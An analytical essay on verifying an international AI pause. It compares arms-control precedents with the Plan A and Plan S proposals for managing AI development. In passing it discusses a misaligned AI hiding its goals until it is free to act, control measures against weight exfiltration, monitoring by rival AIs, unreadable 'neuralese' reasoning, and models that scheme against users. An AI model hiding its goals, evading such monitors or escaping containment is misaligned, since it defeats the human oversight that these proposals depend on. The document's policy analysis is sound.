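*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) addresses a similar question, comparing a state's ability to hide a nuclear weapons program with other states' ability to detect one. Allison and Herzog expect the ability to hide to grow along an S-curve, quickly at first and then more slowly, as commercial demand drives improvements in general-purpose AI. Detection tends to improve in jumps, often after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991. Useful detection tools may go unused for years because of bureaucracy, commercial secrecy or disputes over sovereignty.

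Allison and Herzog's model starts detection at 50 and evasion at 20 on an arbitrary scale, to reflect inspectors' current advantage. If detection didn't improve, evasion would catch up in about five years if it grew by 20 percent a year, or in about 16 months if it doubled every year. A single large improvement in detection could restore the inspectors' lead. Allison and Herzog don't present the model as a forecast, and nobody has measured either ability well enough to use it as one.

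It is too early to say whether AI progress will help covert projects more than it helps the governments trying to detect them. That depends on how many human researchers a covert project can replace with AI and how many chips it can hide, and neither number is known. In 2026, people still supervised AI-led research at Anthropic, so a covert project that started then would have needed skilled staff who might talk. If governments wait to pause until AI can do nearly all of the research, they will have to rely much more on finding chips. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying a research ban and is unsure how easily governments could verify such a ban.

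## What earlier arms control shows about technological change

No government has yet had to comply with an AI pause, so evidence on how changing technology affects such an agreement has to come from agreements on weapons. Some of these lasted for decades while engineers improved both the weapons and the instruments for monitoring them. These improvements sometimes made a limit easier to check. In other cases, both sides obeyed the limit but competed in whatever it didn't cover.

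### Missiles that became easier to count

In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, and by 1962 US intelligence had found the main Soviet space launch sites. But the Soviet military and the space program used the same rockets and launch pads, so it was hard to tell which were meant for weapons. The United States asked to inspect both missile sites and space centers. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

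Eight years later, the two countries signed SALT I, which froze the number of missile launchers but did not provide for inspectors. Each side relied on its own satellites and other "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellites had improved since 1964, but the missiles had also become easier to recognize. The Soviet Union had begun putting them in hardened underground silos, while its space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known sites. By 1971, US intelligence could easily tell the missiles from the space rockets, mainly because of these differences.

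Better monitoring explains only part of the success, because the Soviet Union built silos to protect its missiles from attack, and the silos happened to make the missiles easier to count.

### Hearing underground explosions

The Partial Test Ban of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because seismologists couldn't reliably tell small ones from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. Testing moved underground, where the United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 tests.

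The United States also paid for a worldwide network of standard seismographs. Seismologists learned to recognize explosions by comparing the waves that travel along the earth's surface with those that pass through it, since an earthquake usually makes stronger surface waves than an explosion of similar size. When states signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, they could plan a network of 321 stations that would also detect sound in the sea and air and test the air for radioactive particles. In 2006, the unfinished network detected North Korea's first test, an explosion of less than one kiloton.

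Better instruments made a complete ban on nuclear tests much easier to verify, although a state can still muffle a small test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not come into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly over doubts about verification, and several other countries that must ratify it before it can take effect have not done so either.

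A one-kiloton nuclear explosion in the same kind of rock shook the ground as hard in 1996 as it had in 1963, so better seismic instruments brought lasting gains in detection. AI inspectors would lack this advantage. If the compute needed for a dangerous training run falls by a factor of three each year, then after two years inspectors have to find clusters one-ninth the size just to keep up.

### Limits that counted the wrong thing

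SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. In 1970, the United States had begun deploying missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. It eventually replaced 550 of its 1,000 single-warhead Minuteman missiles with a version that carried three:

(450 × 1) + (550 × 3) = 2,100 warheads

The United States more than doubled the warheads on its Minuteman force without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles from the mid-1970s. Neither country had to break the agreement to do this. The negotiators already knew about the technology, and in 1970 each side had proposed a ban on multiple warheads on terms the other wouldn't accept.

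The next agreement, SALT II (1979), limited missiles with multiple warheads. Satellites couldn't see inside a missile's nose, but each country could watch the other's flight tests. Once either country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, the treaty counted every missile of that type as carrying them.

A limit on chips or FLOP has the same weakness as a limit on launchers, because each chip can do more as training methods improve. Governments could follow SALT II's example and rate every cluster by the most efficient training method anyone is known to have used. However, a new training method is easier to hide than a long-range missile test.

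The naval treaties between the world wars had similar gaps. The Washington treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. It also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons, but not the number of cruisers, so navies competed to build cruisers of almost exactly that size. The London treaty of 1930 capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well, but exempted surface ships below 600 tons. Japan designed torpedo boats to fit the exemption and loaded them so heavily with weapons that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934. Japan also built support ships that it could later convert into aircraft carriers.

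These treaties still restrained battleship building for well over a decade, without inspectors. They didn't stop competition in general, but that matters less if the banned ships are the real danger. Whether the same holds for an AI pause depends on whether the activities it leaves legal, such as better use of existing models, could themselves lead to dangerous AI.

### The Iran deal's one-year rule

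The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers is the closest precedent for an AI pause because it restricted research as well as equipment. Its negotiators used the idea of breakout time, which for Iran meant the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The September 2026 proposal applies the same idea to AI.

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent of the isotope that a bomb needs. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to raise the concentration, typically to below 5 percent for power reactors and about 90 percent for bombs. Iran's breakout time before the deal was two to three months, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. The United States wanted at least a year, to allow time to detect a violation and respond diplomatically or militarily.

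According to a summary from Senator Manchin's office, the Iran nuclear deal required Iran to cut its centrifuges from 19,000 to 6,104 and its stock of enriched uranium from 10,000 kilograms to 300. Iran could enrich only to 3.67 percent, and for ten years only with its first-generation centrifuges. Better centrifuges would have shortened breakout time even if their number stayed the same, so the deal also restricted their development. The text quoted in Reuters' *Iran to conduct R&D for advanced centrifuges in first 10 years* (2015) allowed Iran to test only four advanced types with uranium for ten years and barred it from accumulating the enriched product.

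*Coming Up Short*, a blog post, uses a deliberately crude model to show how much the centrifuges matter. Suppose Iran starts at the deal's limits and enriches its 3.67 percent uranium directly into bomb material. It needs about 1,000 kilograms of this uranium for one bomb, so it has to make 700 more. If it adds two groups of old centrifuges (340 machines) a month, this takes seven months. The final enrichment takes nearly two more, and rearranging the equipment brings the total closer to a year.

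By 2025, Iran had centrifuges that did about six times as much work, and it could install them three times as fast. Under the same starting limits, it would collect the 1,000 kilograms in just over three months and have bomb material in four to five. In the same model, better machines alone would cut the seven months to about five, and faster installation alone to about six. The two gains reinforce each other, as more chips and better training methods do in AI.

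Breakout time also helped to explain and sell the deal, according to a State Department official quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). But the one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, whereas the US government had long thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. Estimates of breakout time for an AI agreement could have the same flaw if they were based on declared data centers and ignored hidden chips.

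### What happened after 2018

The United States left the deal in May 2018 while Iran was complying with it, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 (Arms Control Association, *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*). Over the next two years, Iran developed and deployed more than a thousand advanced centrifuges (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). In April 2021, it also began enriching uranium to 60 percent, most of the way to weapons grade.

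| Date | Estimated time to make uranium for one bomb |
|---|---|
| Before the deal | 2 to 3 months |
| Under the deal, from January 2016 | At least 12 months |
| Mid-2021 | Possibly a few months |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week |

Iran could have reversed some of this by diluting its uranium or shipping it abroad, and by removing the new centrifuges. But CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* warns that what Iran learned from using advanced centrifuges and enriching to 60 percent could permanently prevent a return to a one-year breakout time. According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials agreed that returning to the old limits would no longer provide a full year.

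Even much stricter limits might not be enough. In the crude model, a deal that left Iran with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium would give a breakout time of only six to seven months. *Coming Up Short* assumes that Iran has enough new centrifuges ready to install, but says that nobody outside knows whether it does. If the bombing of 2025 and 2026 destroyed its stocks and factories, breakout would take longer, so governments negotiating a new deal would have to find out what survived.

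*Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article, says that Iran's technical knowledge "cannot be bombed away." The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also ended most inspections. On June 12, Iran had told the IAEA about another plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors had planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency also couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted declared material.

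Similar problems could follow the collapse of an AI pause. Governments could destroy the chips and models a violator had built, but its researchers would remember the methods, so a new pause with the old limits would start with a shorter breakout time. This is a good reason to restrict research from the beginning. If governments struck declared data centers, they could also lose the inspectors they need to find hidden ones.

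The Iran nuclear deal would have weakened even if everyone had complied with it. According to the Congressional Research Service, its limits on centrifuges and uranium were due to begin expiring in January 2026, and breakout time would then have started to fall. *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), from the Institute for Science and International Security, describes a plan Iran had negotiated to expand its centrifuge program during the deal's ninth to thirteenth years.

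### Politics ended most of these agreements

The Iran deal collapsed for political reasons, not because of technical progress. Most of Iran's nuclear progress came after the United States left, and it then made the deal much harder to restore. Japan's withdrawal from the naval treaties was also mainly political. It wanted naval equality with Britain and the United States, gave notice in 1934, and was free of the limits from the end of 1936. The US Senate did not ratify SALT II after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

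New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing data and demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine.

Both sides nevertheless appear to have stayed close to the limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits after 2023, though it thought Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. American officials based this assessment on satellites and other national technical means. Nobody could confirm it on the ground, but the assessment suggests that outside monitoring could still detect fairly small changes.

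In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year without verification. Trump called this a good idea but apparently never answered the offer. When the treaty expired, he said he wanted a new one and called the old one badly negotiated and "grossly violated," according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026). The State Department's findings don't support the claim of gross violation.

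Weapons developments made New START harder to replace. American officials increasingly objected that the treaty did not limit China's growing arsenal, while China refused to accept limits because its arsenal was much smaller. The Federation of American Scientists also considers a space-based American missile shield incompatible with each side accepting its vulnerability to the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed alongside SALT I, is a clearer case of technology weakening an agreement. The United States left it in 2002 to build missile defenses it prohibited.

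When New START ended, both countries also had spare warheads and room for them on missiles and bombers, a danger that the treaty had limited but not removed. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that each country could nearly double its deployed arsenal by loading as many warheads as possible. Bombers could be ready within days or weeks, but loading the submarines would take many months. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, warned the Senate that Russia could quickly get ahead in such a buildup, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Data centers that keep growing during an AI pause would create a similar danger, and if their owners could switch them back to training in days, they could break out of the pause faster than either country could load all its warheads.

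### Dual use and why AI is a hard case

AI has both civilian and military uses, as do most technologies that states have tried to limit. In a 2023 study of 24 weapons technologies, two political scientists argue that how much this matters depends on two features. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses. If they can't, an agreement needs closer inspection. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If its use is widespread, inspectors who check one use will see many other secrets.

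| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits with few obstacles to monitoring | Warships, aircraft, artillery: limits with outside monitoring or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear fuel production, chemical weapons: limits, often with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no limits |

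Nuclear inspections are possible partly because inspecting a uranium plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. The bottom right of the table is much less promising. The one agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

A technology can also move between groups. Long-range missiles moved up the table when they stopped looking like space rockets, while satellites moved down. In the 1960s satellites had a few specialized uses, and the superpowers agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, armies and companies used satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a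 way to prove it. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

The two researchers put AI in the same group as modern satellites. Military and civilian AI differ mainly in software that outsiders can't see, and both armies and companies are likely to use AI in almost everything. They expect attempts to limit military AI to fail, and suggest that states agree on rules for behavior instead. They acknowledge that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Responding that late might be acceptable for a cyberattack but not for superintelligence.

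The difficulty of telling military AI from civilian AI is less of a problem for a pause than for a ban on military AI. A pause would forbid large training runs whoever carried them out, so inspectors wouldn't need to know a model's purpose. They would need to tell training from inference, which is easier while training requires huge clusters with fast connections. Inspections could still expose secrets, because the same data centers may serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies.

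Both features could get worse during a pause. Cheaper training would make a forbidden cluster look more like an ordinary one, and as existing AI spread, inspections would risk exposing more secrets. Governments could counter the first change by having factories make only inference chips, so that a chip capable of training would stand out, much as a missile silo did in 1971. They could limit the second by keeping military work in separate buildings.

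There is no close precedent for controlling chips in this way. The study leaves out components such as microprocessors because they aren't weapons in themselves, and notes that no international agreement has limited the technologies it excludes. The researchers think states had little to gain from limiting them, but that may not be true of AI chips.

### How far the comparison goes

A few selected cases can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates. The cases here are well known partly because technology mattered in them. States also tend to sign agreements they think they can check, so successful treaties make monitoring look easier than it is. The 2023 study avoids some of these selection problems by including every weapons technology that fits its definition, along with failed negotiations. But its most favorable group has only two cases and its least favorable has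 five, and the categories depend on the researchers' own judgment.

AI also differs from these weapons because it can help develop its own successors, and it could help inspectors analyze evidence such as satellite photographs. Enriched uranium does make further enrichment easier, as with Iran's 60 percent stock, which needs little further work to reach 90 percent, but it can't help design better centrifuges. Because the earlier weapons couldn't help with design or inspection, their history can't show whether AI would help violators or inspectors more.

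The Iran deal also kept its most important quantities nearly constant. While its main limits applied, Iran's declared plants were supposed to stay at least a year away from producing enough uranium for a bomb. In Gan's model of an AI pause, by contrast, the time to respond shrinks as compute grows. An AI agreement that copied this feature of the Iran deal would limit total compute as well as how the parties use it.

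Finally, diplomats were slow to fix gaps in earlier agreements. They took eight years to limit the number of cruisers and seven to write limits on multiple warheads into SALT II. If training requirements fell threefold a year, they would fall by a factor of about 2,200 in seven years. An AI pause would need a way to tighten its limits within months, without waiting for a new treaty or giving any one party a veto.

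## Whether to freeze AI or let it advance under the agreement

A pause agreement needs a way to tighten its limits, but governments also have to decide whether to ever loosen them. The AI Futures Project wants AI to advance slowly under joint control, which it calls Plan A. It calls a full halt Plan S, for "Shut It All Down". MIRI's draft agreement is a version of Plan S.

Both plans start by stopping training. Companies resume it after about a year under Plan A, but might wait many years under Plan S.

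### How Plan A lets AI advance

*Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which two countries reach a deal in 2029 and ordinary AI companies resume training in monitored data centers in 2030. Both countries raise a ceiling on capability at the same time and rate. Companies can sell the models they train, and people everywhere can use them. In 2035 the ceiling reaches the level of top human experts, and the countries hold it there until 2040. They restart once they are confident that they can align AI, meaning make it reliably pursue the goals its builders intended. If they aren't confident by 2040, the plan lets them extend the pause indefinitely.

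In a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox), Daniel Kokotajlo describes four principles behind the plan: buy time, make AI research public, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible. Companies would publish how they train their models and what they are working on, but keep the weights secret. A government that disliked a new method could then ask for a worldwide ban before anyone used it on a large scale.

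The AI Futures Project also expects publication to slow research, since companies gain less from discoveries that their rivals can copy. That may be too optimistic. According to a comment on the project's announcement, one of the plan's authors has conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

### Why its authors don't want a long freeze

*Introducing Plan A* predicts that any agreement will eventually break down, noting that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades and the Iran deal barely two years. During a pause, covert projects would continue and training would keep getting cheaper. If governments held AI at the same capability level for the whole pause, they might gain little before the race resumed.

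One author of Plan A puts the chance that the deal dissolves or loses much of its effect within five years at roughly 35 to 40 percent, with wide error bars. If the risk stayed the same in later years, the deal would have only a 36 to 42 percent chance of still working after ten years, and Plan A needs it to last about eleven. The risk might fall once the parties got used to the agreement, but by this estimate Plan A also needs provisions for a collapse.

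*Introducing Plan A* points out that while governments wait for safer AI, they also remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help prevent. Scott Alexander, who wrote it, thinks these risks are worth accepting for a delay of decades but not centuries.

### What expert-level AI could do with the time

The main benefit of letting AI advance is the work it could do. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy, human-level AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as humans, could solve it in a few years.

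The choice between the plans also affects what researchers would have learned by the time an agreement collapsed. If Plan A broke down after three years, they would have had help from improving models throughout and could have studied systems closer to the dangerous ones. Under Plan S, they would have had the same three years but only the models that existed at the start.

*Plan A by AI 2040* also expresses hope that AI will improve government, for example through forecasting tools that voters and politicians trust. Better AI might even stabilize the agreement by making inspections easier. It might also help by enforcing promises that states can't credibly make themselves, which is another hope in the plan. A critic of the plan replies that better public information depends mostly on somebody building the tools. Community notes, for example, which let users of a social network add corrections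 to posts, did not need language models.

This work is useful only if people can trust it. Kokotajlo warns that a capable but misaligned AI might understand that its goals differ from its builders' and hide this until it no longer had to. Plan A therefore doesn't assume at first that the AIs doing the research are aligned. According to *Introducing Plan A*, they would work in guarded data centers with outside connections so slow that copying out their weights would take decades. AI models from other companies and countries would monitor everything they did and refer anything suspicious to people.

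These precautions make it harder for an AI to escape or do damage, but they don't guarantee that its alignment research is correct. An unnoticed error in that research could do the most harm in 2040, when governments would rely on the research to build superintelligence. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A, which he prefers because he thinks every alternative is worse.

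### The case for a full halt

MIRI would stop earlier because nobody knows at what level AI becomes dangerous, and Plan A moves closer to that level each time it raises the ceiling on AI capabilities. Stopping earlier than necessary would deprive the world of some useful technology, but a ceiling that is slightly too high could lead to an existential catastrophe.

More capable models also speed up the research that the agreement is supposed to prevent. By the AI Futures Project's own estimates for companies with full compute, Plan A would move every legal developer from about a year away from superintelligence to about two months away, and keep them there for five years. One commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* doubts that they would stay there, because he expects superintelligence within a few years of having millions of AI systems as good as top human experts. Under Plan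 A, publicly released models would be made bad at AI research, but this works only if every attempt to remove the restriction fails.

MIRI's president, Nate Soares, doubts that AI researchers would make Plan A work. In a reaction quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, he predicts that people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is likely to be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be reluctant to hear it. But he doesn't consider the plan hopeless, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

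A halt also requires fewer difficult decisions than regulating continued progress. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper about a training dataset meant to make its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, although benchmarks don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling other complaints. By the time it begins talks with India, European and American companies seem to have copied the method. Later tests suggest that the method may make models more inclined to scheme against their users, but the president is busy with a war. The commenter thinks this kind of regulation couldn't slow progress by more than half.

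The scenario gives its own example, which the critical post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes at length. In 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, because a safety test before release means little if the model can learn new skills afterwards. Chinese regulators disagree. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten each other, and both countries eventually agree to a ban.

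The post objects that an agreement should have a procedure for exactly this kind of dispute. The AI Futures Project replies that its members debated how much structure to include, that case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation, and that they would welcome a better design. That reply is fair for a first proposal, but the gap is serious because under Plan A the two governments would argue whenever a researcher found something useful, as well as over the violations and exceptions that would be the main disputes under a halt.

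### When each plan is better

Plan A favors Plan S over its own proposal if the deal is stable and more capable AI early in the deal would either help little with safety or create risks that outweigh the help. It favors its own proposal if the deal is unstable and early progress is both helpful and safe.

Their rule gives no clear answer if the deal is unstable and progress is dangerous, which is roughly what a pessimist about both politics and alignment would expect. In that case, advancing could cause disaster directly, while freezing might only postpone it. The rule also gives no clear answer if the deal is stable and progress is safe, but then either plan would probably work.

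The agreement's stability also depends partly on whether governments halt AI or let it advance under Plan A. The author who gave the estimate of 35 to 40 percent guesses that a halt would be more likely to fail, because better AI could provide technologies to stabilize the deal, though he isn't confident. Gan's model gives a reason to expect the opposite. If chips and methods stay constant, so does the time to respond to a secret breakout, but under Plan A chips and methods would improve.

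The disagreement is smaller for this author's preferred version of Plan S, which would stop capability progress for at least three to five years and then let it resume more slowly than under Plan A. MIRI also wants to wait until researchers know how to control superintelligence, but it sets no date. Governments could therefore agree to a halt before deciding which plan to follow, as long as the agreement didn't require them to restart after a year.

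### The overhang objection

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that an agreement to stop training could make the eventual restart more dangerous. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so developers could jump to much more capable models as soon as it ended. Researchers would have less time to study each step than if AI had advanced continuously. She also argued that alignment researchers need to work with state-of-the-art models and would make slower progress without them.

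One reply is that governments can raise the limits gradually. This would release the overhang in small steps if the pause ended as planned, but a collapse of the agreement could release it all at once.

Another reply is to prevent the overhang by stopping chip production. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes going further by destroying a large share of existing AI chips, the advanced factories and the lithography machines, and dispersing the teams that run them. He expects that even if every country then tried to race, rebuilding the supply chain and training cutting-edge AI again would take 10 to 20 years. Governments could use that time to revive the agreement.

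The AI Futures Project responds that a covert project would matter more in such a world. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would give a covert project little advantage because the legal projects would have far more. If the legal projects had almost no chips, a covert project that improved its methods through the 2030s could become the most advanced in the world.

The commenter thinks that countries willing to destroy their own factories would also find and bomb a covert project. He puts the chance that spies would uncover one at over 70 percent. He also believes that most AI chips fail after about five years, which would hurt a project that couldn't replace them. If many chips last longer, or the project has spares, chip failures would limit it less.

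Belrose's objection is a good argument against a short pause that leaves chip production alone, but a much weaker one against a halt that also limits chips. It applies strongly to Plan A, which deliberately creates an overhang. But Plan A addresses her other concern, because researchers keep getting better models to study.

### What happens if Plan A collapses

Tom Davidson examines the consequences of this overhang in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A holds back training methods and gains capability mainly by adding chips. According to the plan's supplement, the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s and more slowly after that. Davidson calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040.

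He then assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The table applies this to an explosion that would have taken one year with the compute of 2030. The last column replaces the factor of five with 3.5 and 8, the ends of the AI Futures Project's range for the effect of a tenfold cut in compute.

| Year of collapse | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion | Range |
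|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 15 days | 6 to 30 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours | 2 hours to 2.4 days |

The 2040 figures are hard to believe. One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If researchers have to wait a week for the result of an experiment, extra chips for other experiments won't shorten the wait. If such waits made up only 5 percent of the year's work, the explosion would still take at least 18 days, however many chips there were.

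Kokotajlo also gave Rodriguez a smaller estimate of the overhang, saying that a race after a collapse might begin with 10 to 100 times as much compute. By Davidson's rule, that would make the explosion 5 to 25 times as fast. Davidson's argument doesn't depend on the extreme figures, because even 18 days would leave governments very little time to notice, agree on what was happening and respond.

Banned algorithms would accumulate as well as chips, because companies would publish new ones even when governments had banned their use. A country that broke the agreement could immediately use all these improvements. More companies and countries would also become able to attempt a breakout, and Davidson thinks each of them might be tempted to go first for fear that another was about to.

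How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an ordinary race was 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster race could hardly be worse. If that risk was 10 percent and a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A could create a danger that wouldn't have existed without it.

The break-even chance of collapse is

(risk with no deal − risk if the plan is completed) ÷ (risk if the plan collapses − risk if it is completed)

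As an invented example, an optimist might put these risks at 10 percent with no deal, 2 percent if Plan A is completed and 40 percent if it collapses. Plan A would then be worse than no deal if its chance of collapse was above 21 percent. A pessimist with estimates of 80, 10 and 95 percent would accept up to an 82 percent chance of collapse. People who agree about how fragile Plan A is can therefore disagree about whether to try it.

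### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

The AI Futures Project proposes to address this problem by giving each country the ability to destroy the other's new chips. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would build its own in Canada. The hosts would receive payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. The chips would also stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted "continue" message from the rival country.

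If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centers, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. The reverse would happen in Mongolia, where China would move to seize the American data centers and the United States would destroy its chips. Each country would keep a protected reserve of chips about as large as its stock before the deal. Any race after a collapse would then start with roughly the compute of 2029, rather than with everything built since.

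The plan has some practical obstacles. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one critic can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers, especially if the reason is that Canada would be easy for the United States to invade. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the review, doesn't think getting their approval would be especially hard if the deal made economic sense. A third power catching up could also complicate the plan. Davidson points out that if Europe placed some data centers near the United States and some near China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones it couldn't reach itself, and China and Europe could cheat together.

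### Would anyone carry it out?

Destroying the chips works only if it happens quickly. Davidson warns that a delay of days could make it fail, because an intelligence explosion might finish or the cheating country might copy its new weights elsewhere before the attack. The country might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism and flown in troops to protect the buildings. He suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centers.

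A quick response also needs a clear warning. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this with nuclear deterrence, where radar stations can detect a missile launch. But the evidence of an AI breakout might be an unusual pattern of computing that experts interpret differently. A president who waited for them to agree might respond too late, while acting sooner might destroy two economies over a false alarm.

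The hardest part is deciding to attack. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from attacking. Plan A requires the country that discovers a violation to attack, even though it expects to lose its own data centers in return. Davidson argues that this fear of retaliation would discourage it from punishing the violator.

Carrying out the threat would cause enormous losses. The cheating country could quickly replace its data centers if robots and chip factories survived, so each side would have to destroy those too. By the late 2030s, robots and chip factories might make up most of the physical economy. Suppose a country would lose half of everything it valued by carrying out the threat. Its leaders would do so only if they thought that holding back added more than 50 percentage points to the chance of losing everything. Even if the leaders who signed the deal believed this,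 their successors might not.

The threat may also be less believable from China than from the United States. Davidson gives the scenario's planned shares of world compute in 2040 as 35 percent for the United States and 20 percent for China, but the protected reserves would be split 80 to 8. Destroying the new chips would therefore increase the United States' compute from less than twice China's to ten times China's. This means China would worsen its own relative position by punishing the United States for cheating, while the United States would improve its position by punishing China.

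*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the opposite possibility, that China might trigger the destruction deliberately if its economy depended less on AI chips. China could then dominate the United States. An unstable leader in either country might also use the threat in an unrelated dispute. Governments would probably think about such cases before putting their most valuable assets within a rival's reach.

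Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI bomb the data centers without human approval. This would remove human hesitation but make a false alarm far more destructive, and governments would have to trust a kind of AI system that researchers can't yet show to be reliable.

The threat of Mutually Assured Compute Destruction might still deter a government that isn't sure whether its rival would carry it out. It is most believable early on, when there are fewer chips to destroy and the leaders who signed the deal are more likely to be in office. But Plan A depends on it most later, when more chips have accumulated.

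### The two designs compared

The table compares Plan A with a halt that limits training, chips and research. A halt that let chip production continue would do much worse on the first two rows.

| | Full halt (Plan S) | Managed advance (Plan A) |
|---|---|---|
| **Breakout time** | Stays long if governments hold chips and methods nearly constant; shrinks as secret research progresses | Perhaps a decade for a covert project with few chips; possibly weeks or less for a country that seizes its declared data centers |
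| **Overhang** | Small, apart from new methods that developers haven't used | Large and growing, in chips and in published methods that governments have banned |
| **Monitoring load** | Find hidden chips and stop forbidden training and research | All of that, plus judge each new method and model and guard expert-level AI |
| **Useful AI labor** | Only from models at the level of the freeze | Potentially billions of expert-level researchers, if people can trust their work |
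| **Pressure to leave** | Grows with impatience and unmet demand for better AI | Lower while growth is shared, but a successful breakout becomes more valuable |

Plan A's heavier monitoring would also affect ordinary users. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says the plan would allow only 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing worldwide with a full guarantee that nobody keeps users' data, and up to 100 billion without that guarantee. If most work and politics ran through AI, governments could read almost everything. The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A would still work with far more private computing, and that surveillance would probably be worse in a race. Even so, voters who objected to the surveillance could add to the pressure to leave the agreement.

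The pressure would also differ between countries. Davidson worries that Plan A would let China nearly catch up in compute and copy the best American methods. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed the chips, China would be in a much better position to win than it is today. American leaders might foresee this and refuse to sign, or leave before China caught up. China might not feel it needed a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates that China is only about eight months behind in AI models, and notes that it already leads in batteries, robots and electricity production.

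The AI Futures Project says that whichever country is falling behind will have more reason to want a deal. That is probably true when governments sign, but Plan A would then narrow the gap between the countries, giving the trailing country less reason to stay. A halt that kept the gap as it was would be easier for the leading country to accept, though the trailing country might think it would stay behind permanently.

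### Limiting chips while methods improve

Davidson proposes reversing Plan A's approach. Governments would ban new data centers and chip factories and let AI advance slowly through better methods. Researchers would still get better models, but if the agreement collapsed, much less unused compute would become available.

The main drawback is that improving methods may be a more dangerous way to make AI smarter than adding chips. Developers with plenty of chips can use very large models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language, so people can check it. If chips were scarcer, developers would have a stronger incentive to use "neuralese", in which a smaller model reasons in numbers that people can't read. Davidson thinks researchers will have to learn to align such systems eventually, but he would prefer that they have safer AI to help them.

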